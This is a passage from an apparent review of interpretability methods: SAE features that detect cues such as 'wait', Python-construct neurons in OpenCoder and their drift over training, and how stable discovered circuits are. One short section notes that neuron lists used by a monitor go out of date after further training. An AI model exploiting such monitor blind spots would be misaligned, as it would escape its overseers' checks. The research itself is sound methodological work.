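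*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that rare SAE features active on a text stayed active on 69% of its paraphrases, and were active on 45% of paraphrases of other texts. If an ordinary feature has an independent 31% chance of missing each paraphrase, it has about a 64% chance of missing at least three across two rounds of five. This is approximate because the two studies define "inactive" differently, but it suggests that three false negatives are weak evidence against a feature.

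The speed of the search is more informative. About three quarters of the features needed only one or two rounds, so at least three of at most ten texts of each kind caused failures. A failure rate of 30% is high for text without reasoning, even when the text was written to cause failures. For paraphrases, 30% is close to the base rate. A better measure for them would be the share of paraphrases on which the feature stays active, compared with the same share for features unrelated to reasoning.

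### Amplifying the features

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study on layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. They took the three candidates with the largest d for mathematics and added each one's direction to the residual stream at twice its maximum activation. The preprint gives these accuracies on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

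| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The preprint describes these as minimal changes or slight degradations, and the conference version mentions only minimal changes. A fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, and 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention may have damaged the output in general. On AIME, a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

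Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, found instead that amplifying their reasoning features raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made traces 20.5% longer. They also provide evidence that the features exist only in models with reasoning capabilities. But a detector for "wait" could also be specific to these models, since they write the word far more often. A feature that promotes "wait" could also lengthen the trace and so improve the answer. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking token with "wait" substantially raised its accuracy on competition problems.

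Features chosen by their effect on words can be useful for controlling a model. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first kept only features that raise the scores of keywords for a reasoning strategy, which eliminated over 99% of all features, and then ranked the rest by how well they controlled the model. Steering with the chosen features could redirect a model from a wrong line of reasoning to a correct one, and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. So a gain or loss from steering does not establish what a feature represents. Ma and colleagues accept this and treat their steering results as supplementary.

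### Why a sparsity penalty favours cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors among SAE features. In a simplified model, they show that a sparsity penalty can preserve a stable signal that occupies few dimensions while suppressing variation spread over many. If a cue always accompanies reasoning, the SAE may keep the cue and lose much of what distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

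A small case shows how this works. Suppose the SAE's directions are at right angles, and an activation has a component of size b along one of them. The SAE picks a value z to minimise

(b − z)² + λ|z|

For positive b, the best choice is z = b − λ/2, or zero if b is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE sets every component below 0.5 to zero and reduces every larger one by 0.5.

Suppose the cue contributes a component of 3 along a single direction, and the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each of its components is 3/√100 = 0.3.

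| Signal | Components | Value kept in each |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 of size 3 | 2.5 |
| Reasoning, spread over 100 directions | 100 of size 0.3 | 0 |
| Reasoning, spread over 4 directions | 4 of size 1.5 | 1.0 |

The cue and the reasoning are equally large in the original activation, but the SAE keeps most of the cue and none of the reasoning, which is spread across 100 components. Representing the cue exactly would remove 9 units of squared error for a penalty of 3, while representing all the reasoning components would remove the same error for a penalty of 30. Comparing traces with ordinary text can then find only the cue.

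The Gemma SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total size, but the result is similar. If the penalty is 1 per active feature, the cue is worth keeping because it removes 9 units of error, but the reasoning components are not, because each removes only 0.09.

The case depends on three assumptions: the cue is present in every trace and always has the same direction, the reasoning in every trace is spread thinly over many directions, and the SAE's directions are fixed and at right angles to each other. Real SAEs learn their directions and usually have more of them than the activation has dimensions.

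The result depends crucially on the second assumption. If all reasoning added a component of 3 along one common direction, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. If each trace instead had a component of 3 along just one of the 100 directions, the SAE would keep that too, but each feature would be active on only about 1% of traces and would score poorly in the contrast. The mathematics explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is distributed across directions in a particular way, but whether reasoning in language models is distributed that way is an empirical question.

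### Running the test on a set of neurons

The criteria require one feature to represent the whole concept, which may be too strict. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may come from many features, layers or time steps working together, and that failing to find a reasoning feature doesn't mean the model doesn't reason.

A set can meet criteria that none of its members meets. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on any reasoning and 3 on a different cue word. Each neuron fails the insertion test, because its cue word activates it more than reasoning does. But inserting one cue word into ordinary text gives the set an average activation of only 1, while reasoning without any cue words gives it an average of 2. SAE features that blend two senses of a word could combine in the same way.

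The test needs few changes for a set of MLP neurons, and paraphrases of code are easy to check. A researcher could test a set that supposedly represents loops as follows.

1. Standardise each neuron's activation against ordinary code, reverse the sign of neurons that become less active on loops, and average the results into one score. The signs and the members of the set have to be fixed before the test begins.
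2. Find the tokens in real loops at which the score is highest, which might be `for`, `in` and the colon.
3. Insert these tokens into code without loops, for example in comments, as in the control prompts of *CSP-Atlas*. Insert the same number of random tokens in the same places for comparison.
4. Rewrite the loops without `for` and `in`, for example as `while` loops, and run both versions to confirm that they give the same result. A `while` loop still has a colon, so the colon needs a separate test.
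5. Repeat everything with random sets of equally active neurons.

Two shares summarise the result, one for the cue and one for the concept. These scores are invented, and ordinary code scores 0 by definition:

| Input | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens inserted | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cue tokens inserted | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Original `for` loops | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Same loops rewritten with `while` | 1.6 | 0.4 |

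In set A, the cues account for (0.5 − 0.2) / 2.0 = 15% of the response to real loops, and 80% of the response remains after the rewriting. In set B, the figures are 75% and 20%, so set B mostly detects the keyword. A set with figures of 60% and 70% would respond to both the keyword and the loops, a result that doesn't fit any of the four classes of Ma and colleagues.

The same procedure works for reasoning, except that people have to check whether the paraphrases preserve the logic. Neurons may even be better to examine than SAE features, because the sparsity penalty in SAEs removes the weak components of a concept that is spread over many directions.

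## Measuring a concept's neurons against noise and through training

A score for a set of neurons is hard to interpret unless we know how much it varies between batches of prompts. A set that scores 2.0 on one batch of loops might score 1.9 on the next, or 0.8. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) measured this variation for Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B. Unlike *CSP-Atlas*, its method records hidden-layer neurons, reads them at the keyword and includes a baseline of ordinary code.

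### Three sets of prompts

A program generates the prompts in three sets:

- Set A has the construct in its normal role, such as `for x in range(n):`.
- Set B has the same keyword outside that role, in a string, comment, docstring or name. If the keyword has a second role, some prompts use that too, such as the `for` of a comprehension.
- Set C is ordinary code, written without any particular construct in mind.

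The program picks variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring statements at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. For each construct, sets A and B each have 720 prompts, which combine eight versions of the construct with 90 surroundings. For example, one version of `for` iterates over a range and counts something, while another iterates over an attribute and exits early.

Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs and kept 169. The other 19, which include assignments and function and class definitions, failed the requirement that the model receive the same token in at least 80% of the prompts in sets A and B. Of the 169, 143 are built-in names such as `len` and 26 are elements of Python's grammar, so a median over all the constructs mostly describes built-in names.

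The token check covers only indented code. At the left margin, a real loop begins with a `for` token that has no leading space, whereas `for` in a string or comment usually follows a space and is a different token. A third of the loop prompts are at the left margin, so comparing them with set B may not fully remove the effect of the token.

### From activations to a score

A neuron's response to a construct is its mean activation on set A minus its mean activation on set B, both at the construct's first token. Some neurons vary by tenths and others by tens, so Wilam restates each activation x in units of the neuron's ordinary spread:

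z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and spread on set C. The score is the mean of z on set A minus the mean of z on set B. These three neurons are invented:

| Neuron | Mean on loops (A) | Mean on keyword alone (B) | Ordinary spread (C) | A − B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop neuron | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Keyword neuron | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Highly variable neuron | 12 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

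If the loop neuron averages 1.0 on ordinary code, its z is 2.8 on loops and 0.8 on the keyword alone, a difference of 2.0. The keyword neuron scores 0 no matter how strongly it responds to `for`, and so does a neuron that is equally active on all code. The third neuron has the largest raw difference, 3, but that is small for a neuron whose activation normally varies by 10.

A neuron's ordinary behaviour also depends on the token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons in the OPT models that are active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. Wilam therefore calculates μ and σ separately for 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token classes and five parts of the prompt. This choice affects which neurons are selected, since the selections made with coarser divisions typically overlapped with the original by 73% to 87%.

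The selection for each construct is the 5% of neurons with the largest scores, or 7,373 of the model's 147,456.

The rest of the loop can't affect the activation at the keyword, so a neuron could score highly there just by detecting the start of a new statement, which `while` and `if` also mark.

### Drawing the prompts twice

To measure noise, Wilam's program generates the prompts twice, using the same eight versions of each construct but new names and surroundings. Each batch gives one score per neuron. The distance between the two lists of scores is the noise unit:

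d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. The median cosine was 0.986, which gives a d of about 0.17. If a construct's scores at two points in training had a cosine of 0.90, their distance would be 0.45, or 2.7 noise units.

The two batches also give two selections of neurons. For `for`, these share 87% of their neurons at the end of training, which is the most overlap we can expect between them and any other selection. Two random selections would share 5%. (These percentages are shares of members, not Jaccard overlaps.) In an untrained network with random weights, the two selections typically shared 28%, so the prompts alone produce some agreement, but far less than training does.

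The noise unit is too small because both batches use the same eight versions of the construct. When Wilam used it to correct the agreement between batches, the corrected value exceeded 1, which is impossible, for about 150 of the 188 constructs. Wilam therefore calculates intervals by resampling the eight versions with replacement. These intervals were still too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 constructs.

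### Two null tests and seven other checks

Wilam requires two null tests before interpreting any scores. The first shuffles the labels A and B among the prompts and recalculates the scores. The second splits one set in half and treats the halves as A and B. Any response that remains in these tests is noise, and the real response must exceed the 95th percentile of that noise.

The real response was typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile in the first test and 12.8 times in the second, and never less than 6 times. Wilam ran the tests on only 31 constructs because each test requires a separate record for every prompt. Twenty shuffles per construct give only a rough estimate of the 95th percentile, but the margins are so large that this hardly matters.

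Passing these tests shows that the model processes sets A and B differently, but not that the construct is the reason. The remaining seven checks measure what else affects the scores:

| What the check varies or measures | Constructs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A second batch of prompts | 188 | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts | 31 | 56 of the 720 are typically enough for a cosine of 0.99 with the full result |
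| Prompt length | 31 | Affects 2.4% of neurons for the median construct, but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
| Mixture of surroundings | 188 | Moves the scores by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Width of the intervals | 188 | Right for the median construct, too narrow for 33 |
| Other constructs in the prompt | 8 | Sets A and B don't match for any of the eight |
| Minimum allowed value of σ | 188 | Almost no effect |

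The scores depend on the mixture of code that surrounds a construct, which is a serious limitation. When Wilam reweighted the same prompts to represent a different mixture, the scores stayed within one noise unit for only 4 of the 188 constructs. The overall pattern was similar, with a median cosine of 0.91 between the new and original scores. But a list of loop neurons is specific to loops in a certain mixture of code, so a researcher who uses another mixture should expect a somewhat different list.

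The design failed to match sets A and B on other constructs. For eight compound statements, including `for`, `if` and `while`, the share of prompts with any given neighbouring construct was supposed to differ by at most 15 percentage points between the sets. The largest difference ranged from 19 to 68 points across the statements. For `while`, every prompt in set B contains a comparison, but only 69% of those in set A do. Some of the apparent response to `while` could therefore be a response to having fewer comparisons nearby.

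Wilam could correct the mismatch for only two statements, by giving some prompts in set B more weight. This changed the scores by 2.95 noise units for `for` and 5.50 for `with`. The neurons selected for `for` stayed the same, within noise, but the old and new selections for `with` shared only 77% of their neurons, compared with over 90% for selections from two batches of prompts. The mismatch seems to have little effect on the selection for `for`, but it does affect the one for `with`. Its effect on the other six statements is unknown.

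Some of the sensitivity to length comes from the method. Extra code before a loop moves `for` into a later part of the prompt, where Wilam uses a different μ and σ. Holding these constant lowers the share of affected `for` neurons from 49% to 31%, which is still large.

Wilam uses only the two null tests to decide whether the method works on a model, and treats the other seven as limits on what one can conclude. This is reasonable if readers check the limits for the construct they care about, because a construct can pass both null tests and still have a known confound.

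### One word in two roles, one role with two tokens

Wilam used the selections to ask whether the neurons for `for` follow the token or its role.

| Selections compared | Token | Role | Members shared | Most one could expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and comprehension | Same | Different | 25–27% | 87% |
| Indented loop and loop at the left margin | Different | Same | 49% | 84–85% |

If the neurons followed the token alone, loops and comprehensions should share close to 87% of them. If they followed the role alone, loops with either token should share about 84%. Both measured overlaps are far below these predictions and far above the 5% expected by chance, so Wilam concludes that the neurons follow neither the token nor the role alone. The `if` statement and the conditional expression `a if b else c` gave a similar result, sharing 27% of their neurons.

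The table makes the case against a token-based explanation look stronger than it is. The scores subtract the response to the keyword outside its role, so neurons that respond only to the word `for` tend to drop out of both selections before the comparison. For constructs whose keyword has a second role, about a fifth of the prompts in set B use it in that role. The score for loops therefore subtracts part of the response to comprehensions, and vice versa, which reduces the overlap between the two selections. The result is good evidence that the model processes loops and comprehensions differently, but it doesn't show that few neurons respond to the word.

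The two `for` tokens have unrelated embeddings, so the half that the two selections share must reflect something that loops have in common. The other half could come from the tokens or from their surroundings, since indented loops are inside functions and methods. The imperfect token matching at the left margin may also make the selections look more different than they are.

Exceeding chance is easy in these comparisons. Across all pairs of the 169 constructs, two selections typically share 13% of their neurons, so loops and comprehensions share about twice as many as a typical pair. The neurons selected for loops appear in all 24 layers, and many of them are also selected for many other constructs. Three neurons are selected for all 169 constructs.

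Wilam clustered the constructs by the neurons they share, and the clusters matched categories such as exceptions, warnings, built-in functions and comprehensions. Compound statements did not form a cluster, so the selections are less likely to consist mainly of neurons for the start of a statement. The categories that Wilam scored did not include the six single-statement keywords that clustered together in *CSP-Atlas*.

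The pairs from different categories that shared the most were `del` with `delattr` and `global` with `globals`. Wilam describes them as statements and built-in functions that do the same job. But the names in each pair also start with the same letters, and possibly the same token, and the activations are read at that first token. A better test would use a statement and a function that do similar things but have unrelated names.

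### Removing the selected neurons

To test whether the neurons affect the output, Wilam also set each construct's 7,373 neurons to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets of the same size. The test covers 16 constructs whose grammar restricts the next token, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. Wilam measured the damage using the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, in nats.

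| Training tokens so far | Median extra loss over random sets | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^(−0.40) ≈ 0.67, a fall of about a third. The effect varies widely between constructs, and for `try` it was 5.95 nats, which divides the probability by almost 400. But at the end of training, only 8 of the 16 selections did more damage than any of 320 random sets.

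So the selected neurons matter for the model's predictions, and they matter more as training goes on. It is less clear how much of this is related to the constructs, because the random sets were not equally active. Wilam points out that ablating neurons with large activations tends to have a larger effect. When the selection used a single μ and σ for all positions, it included more neurons whose activations are large only because of the position in the prompt, and the effect rose to 0.73 nats. A fairer comparison would use random sets matched for activity and also measure the loss on unrelated code, where the same neurons might be just as important.

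### Saturated probes and unstable peaks

A simpler way to look for a construct is to train a linear probe to tell set A from set B. Wilam trained such probes on one layer at a time and tested them on unseen versions of the construct. On the trained model, median accuracy was already 99.8% after 4 billion tokens and was 99.9% later on. Even loops and comprehensions were 99.9% separable. Because accuracy was close to 100% for nearly every construct, it can't be used to rank them or track them through training.

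Probes on the untrained network's hidden-layer neurons reached a median accuracy of 80%, although random weights cannot represent a loop. The two sets evidently differ in the text before the keyword, and even a random network preserves some of that difference. A probe's accuracy of 99.9% on a trained model is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the concept.

The layer with the largest response, which many studies report, was also fragile. For 41% of constructs, this peak was in the last layer, so leaving out that layer moved it. Including or excluding the last layer can therefore change whether a construct seems to belong in the middle of the network or at the end. For this reason, Wilam compares constructs across all the neurons at once.

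### Neurons that keep changing after the model has learned

Wilam's companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (also November 2026), applies the same method to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. It follows the 169 constructs through 35 checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate.

The model learned the basic grammar early. At positions where a construct restricts the next token, the loss mostly reached its floor within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. After that, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose in the other four. Over the same period, ablating the current neurons did more and more damage.

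The neurons selected for each construct kept changing during training. Two batches of prompts at a single checkpoint give selections that differ by about 16%. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, another 40% of the neurons differed soon after the 84-billion-token point, and another 30% near the end of training. The change slowed but didn't stop for any of the 169 constructs.

Wilam had predicted in writing that the selections would settle, and in the first analysis 12 constructs appeared to do so. All 12 appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, because the last checkpoints were compared with closer neighbours and so looked more similar. Wilam then made the rule stricter, and no construct met it. Changing the rule after seeing the data is reason for some suspicion, but Wilam also tested the new rule on artificial cases. It detected 99% of abrupt settlings and nearly all gradual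 ones up to 500 billion tokens, but no gradual ones at 1 trillion tokens or later. Some constructs could therefore have been settling slowly when the record ended.

Neurons hovering around the 5% threshold don't account for all of the change. In 92.5% of the cases where a neuron left the selection, its score fell by more than it differed between the two batches of prompts. The selection also kept changing under stricter and looser thresholds, which selected from about 700 to 14,000 neurons.

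Neurons that left a selection later returned to it after 57% of departures, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside it, and the median absence was 10,000 steps. However, the selection as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Wilam interprets this to mean that the model has a lasting pool of neurons that can serve a construct, and that the selection is a sample from this pool that changes between checkpoints.

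The cause is unknown. Wilam favours the idea that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and that random variation in the training updates moves the model between them. One theory predicts slower drift for common constructs, but Wilam found no such relation. New material is probably not the main cause. According to *OpenCoder* (2024), the model's training on 2 trillion tokens went through the data four times, so the neurons kept changing while the model was training on repeated code.

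The one clear trend was that the model's treatment of statements whose keyword has two tokens became less dependent on the token as training went on. At the first checkpoint, the selections for the two `for` tokens overlapped 44% as much as selections from two batches of prompts would. By the end, this figure had risen to 59%, and it also rose for the other keywords with two tokens.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend over training. When Wilam measured responses in raw activations, the response fell over training for 148 of the 169 constructs. In units of ordinary spread, it rose for 144, because the spread was shrinking. A researcher who looked only at standardised scores would conclude that the model's response to constructs it had learned long before was still growing.

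### How long a list of neurons stays valid

Of the 7,373 neurons selected for a construct at 84 billion tokens, only about 1,000 (14%) were still selected at the end of training, compared with 370 expected by chance. Removing the old selection from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. Wilam concludes that the old neurons can't be distinguished from random ones. The interval is wide, so they may have kept some of their function, but they contributed clearly less than the current selection.

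A list of neurons therefore describes one checkpoint and stays valid as long as the weights don't change. After further training, a monitor that uses the list may read the wrong neurons, even if the model's behaviour looks the same. Anyone who relies on the list should repeat the selection after each update, and test the old list on the new model before reusing it.

How quickly a list of neurons goes out of date seems to depend on the type of training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) studied models whose MLP blocks consist of many smaller blocks, only a few of which are used for each token. It ranked neurons by their contribution on different kinds of text, such as mathematics or code. The rankings at the first and last checkpoints of pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34 in one model and 0.45 in another. Supervised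 fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed the rankings much less, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.85 before and after. Later stages barely changed them. A list made after fine-tuning should therefore last longer than one made during pretraining, at least for broad kinds of text.

How much a concept's neurons change during training also depends on the model's architecture. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the 1% of neurons that contributed most to recalling facts at successive checkpoints. The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is about 0.5%. In an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap never exceeded 10.2% and had fallen to 4.9% by the end of training. In a mixture-of-experts model, it rose to 44.2%.

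Other results suggest more stability. Yao and colleagues found 21 neurons that carried much of the information about the subject's grammatical number in Pythia-1B an eighth of the way through training, and 18 of them were still in the circuit at the end. Wilam points out that this circuit is far smaller than a selection of 7,373 neurons, and that Yao and colleagues chose its neurons by their estimated effect on the verb instead of by their activation. The selection method may matter more than the size, because Wilam's narrower selections also kept changing. *Universal neurons*, which have close counterparts in separately trained copies of a model, also persist fairly well. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they became more stable later in training.

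The attention heads that perform a function can change during training while the function stays the same. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in three models of about a billion active parameters. The heads that first did this had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with those that did it at the end of training. One head that no longer met the criterion had moved to an earlier step of the same process, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Some of the neurons that left Wilam's selections may also have changed roles rather than become irrelevant.

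Wilam's findings come from one training run of one model, OpenCoder, and the prompts are synthetic code in one language, although the model learned from 607. Wilam alone designed the prompts, checks and analysis, and has released the code and most of the data needed to repeat them. Wilam has reported only the token check on a second model, Pythia-1.4B, where 166 of the 188 constructs passed. OpenCoder's developers pretrained it at a constant learning rate, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens while lowering the rate. The set of selected neurons changed more slowly in this second phase for all 169 constructs, but the training data changed at the same time, so it is unclear whether a lower learning rate would also stabilise the neurons in other models.

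## Comparing circuits across prompts, samples and tasks

The choice of prompts can distort comparisons between lists of neurons, whether the lists are for different concepts or the same one. Two concepts may appear to share a circuit because their prompts share vocabulary. For example, loops and comprehensions both contain `for`, so neurons that detect the word can end up in both lists. One concept may also appear to have several circuits because its prompts follow different templates (sentence patterns). "The keys near the car" and "The athlete that the managers like" both test subject–verb agreement, but a model might find the subject differently in each.

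### What to compare an overlap with

Wilam's lists each contain 7,373 of OpenCoder-1.5B's 147,456 neurons. Two random lists of this size would share about 369 neurons on average (7,373 × 7,373 / 147,456), with a standard deviation of about 18. An overlap of 450 neurons, only 6% of each list, would therefore almost never happen by chance.

Random lists of neurons are too weak a baseline, because some neurons are more likely to be selected than others. If only a tenth of the neurons varied enough to be selected for anything, two lists drawn at random from that tenth would share half their members. If both lists contained the same 3,000 detectors of the word `for` and were otherwise random, they would share about 3,130 neurons, or 42%, without having any concept in common. A better baseline is the typical overlap between unrelated concepts whose prompts are built the same way, which was 13%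 for Wilam's Python constructs.

An overlap also needs a ceiling, which is the overlap between lists from two samples of prompts for the same concept. The observed value can then be placed between the two:

rescaled overlap = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose two concepts share 40% of their neurons and the floor is 13%. If the ceiling is 87%, as it was for `for`, the rescaled overlap is (40 − 13) / (87 − 13) = 27 / 74 ≈ 0.36, and the concepts have clearly different lists of neurons. If the ceiling is only 45%, the rescaled overlap is 27 / 32 ≈ 0.84, and the two concepts differ little more than two samples of one concept do.

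### Circuits from resampled prompts

Two circuits found for the same task may overlap little if they come from different samples of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from limited data. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers average it over a dataset and keep the edges whose average is above a cutoff. Small errors in the averages can change which edges are kept. Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.50 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, so if the cutoff is 0.48, the edge will fall below it in about a third of datasets.

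They repeated circuit discovery in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: subject–verb agreement, naming the recipient of an object, and completing a range of years with a later year. The circuits consisted of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. The agreement experiments did not include paraphrasing, so the last column below averages only the five combinations of model and task with results for all three kinds of variation.

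| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard overlap | Average for the same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The order is surprising, because resampling a dataset should change the circuit about as much as drawing a new dataset of the same size. The circuits from resampled data were also much worse. On the recipient task in Llama-3.2-1B, they gave different answers from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The datasets probably differed in size or variety, so these numbers are weak evidence that paraphrasing matters less than sampling.

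Some of the circuits were also tiny. In one comparison of methods, those for the recipient task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges. If two six-edge circuits differ by one edge each, their Jaccard overlap is 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits with fewer than ten edges miss this threshold if they differ by even one edge each, so the threshold should probably depend on circuit size.

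The choice of method matters at least as much as the data. For the task about years, two versions of the same method, with different rules for averaging and ablation, found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only 3. Still, the selected edges are far from random. Across 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, found with varying data and settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared, and seven of them appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. There seems to be a small core of edges and a larger group that appear in only some circuits, much like the pool of neurons that Wilam found during training.

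*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became more consistent between runs as the number of examples grew. Circuits with different components can also have similar functions. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of SAE features. Two samples of prompts about sycophancy gave circuits with an edge overlap of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each vector is an average over many features, which hides differences between the circuits, but the two vectors also had nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour.

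### One task, several templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the effect of sampling from that of wording. To study sampling, Wu et al. drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits within each template. They found that a better score makes the circuits more stable.

The usual score is a form of integrated gradients that moves the input, rather than each activation, in equal steps. It gives every step's gradient the same weight, even if most of an activation's change happened in one step. An alternative, conductance, multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step and by 1 in the second, and the metric rises by 1 per unit of activation in the first step and not at all in the second. The true effect is 3. Integrated gradients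 multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5, which gives 2, while conductance gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Across four models and three tasks, circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients and were about equally faithful.

Wording was a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

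Averaging can reconcile this with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases. If half the prompts in a dataset use one template and half use another, the edges with the highest average scores will include important ones from both. A second dataset with the same mixture will give nearly the same edges, even if no single prompt uses all of them. A stable circuit is therefore no evidence that one mechanism handles every prompt.

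A circuit found on one template can also fail completely on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent", where the next verb must agree with "parent". They measured the probability of correct verbs minus that of incorrect ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
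| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The senators circuit made the model favour the wrong verb on the second prompt, while the circuit for the second prompt worked fairly well on the first. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, about ten times as many as random circuits of those sizes would. A circuit can therefore fail to transfer to another prompt even when it overlaps with that prompt's circuit far more than chance would predict. This is only one pair, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

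One might expect sparse models to avoid this problem, because a model with few connections has less room for separate mechanisms. Wu and colleagues tested this on the code models of Gao and colleagues, with one task about closing quotation marks and another about what follows `else` and `elif`. They compared circuits for prompts from different templates:

| Model | Quotation marks | `else` and `elif` |
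|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, similar test loss (3.7 million nonzero weights) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparsest (0.9 million nonzero weights) | 0.34 | 0.45 |

At a similar test loss, the sparse model's circuits overlapped no more than the dense model's. Among the sparse models, removing more weights raised the overlap between templates, but also between the two unrelated tasks. The sparsest model may just have fewer parts, each used for more purposes, without having merged its mechanisms.

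Every circuit in this comparison contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, whether or not the task needed that many. Edges that contribute almost nothing could therefore hide a small core that the circuits share. Comparing the smallest sufficient circuit for each template would be a better test.

A task has an unlimited number of possible templates, but a model may handle them with a limited number of mechanisms. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small, for example, formed only two groups. Wu and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they conclude from the number of templates that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. A researcher can find a circuit for each template, group the templates by how much their circuits overlap, and then test each group's circuit on templates not used to find it.

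Comparing faithfulness scores for single prompts can be misleading, because a score can be very large when the full model's metric barely changes. If a prompt changes the full model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.20. Dividing the circuit's total change over all prompts by the full model's total change avoids these extreme values.

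### Certifying a circuit against changes to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps only the components that remain in a circuit when the dataset changes. The method works with any procedure for finding circuits.

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Find a circuit in each subset.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise abstain. In practice, a statistical margin allows for the limited number of subsets.

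Components on which the method abstains are left out of the final circuit. The guarantee covers r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

An edited example can't affect a subset that doesn't contain it. The chance that a subset contains none of r edited examples is pʳ, so r edits can lower a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ therefore stays above τ − (1 − pʳ), which is at least one half when the condition holds.

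Most of the image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. These values satisfy the condition for one edit, since 0.6 is more than 0.55, but not for two, since 0.6² is 0.36. Covering five edits at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time. Anani and colleagues state the guarantee as one that the decision will not change, but this argument shows only that the component keeps a majority. Its share could still fall below τ, and the method would then abstain.

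In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a recipient shrank from 30% of the model's edges to 13%, and the one for predicting years shrank from 4% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy in either. In an image model, the certified neurons for "digital watch" responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded neurons responded to hands and wrists.

The accuracy gains in image models are less convincing. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Testing the circuits on images of other classes would show whether they can tell their own class from the rest.

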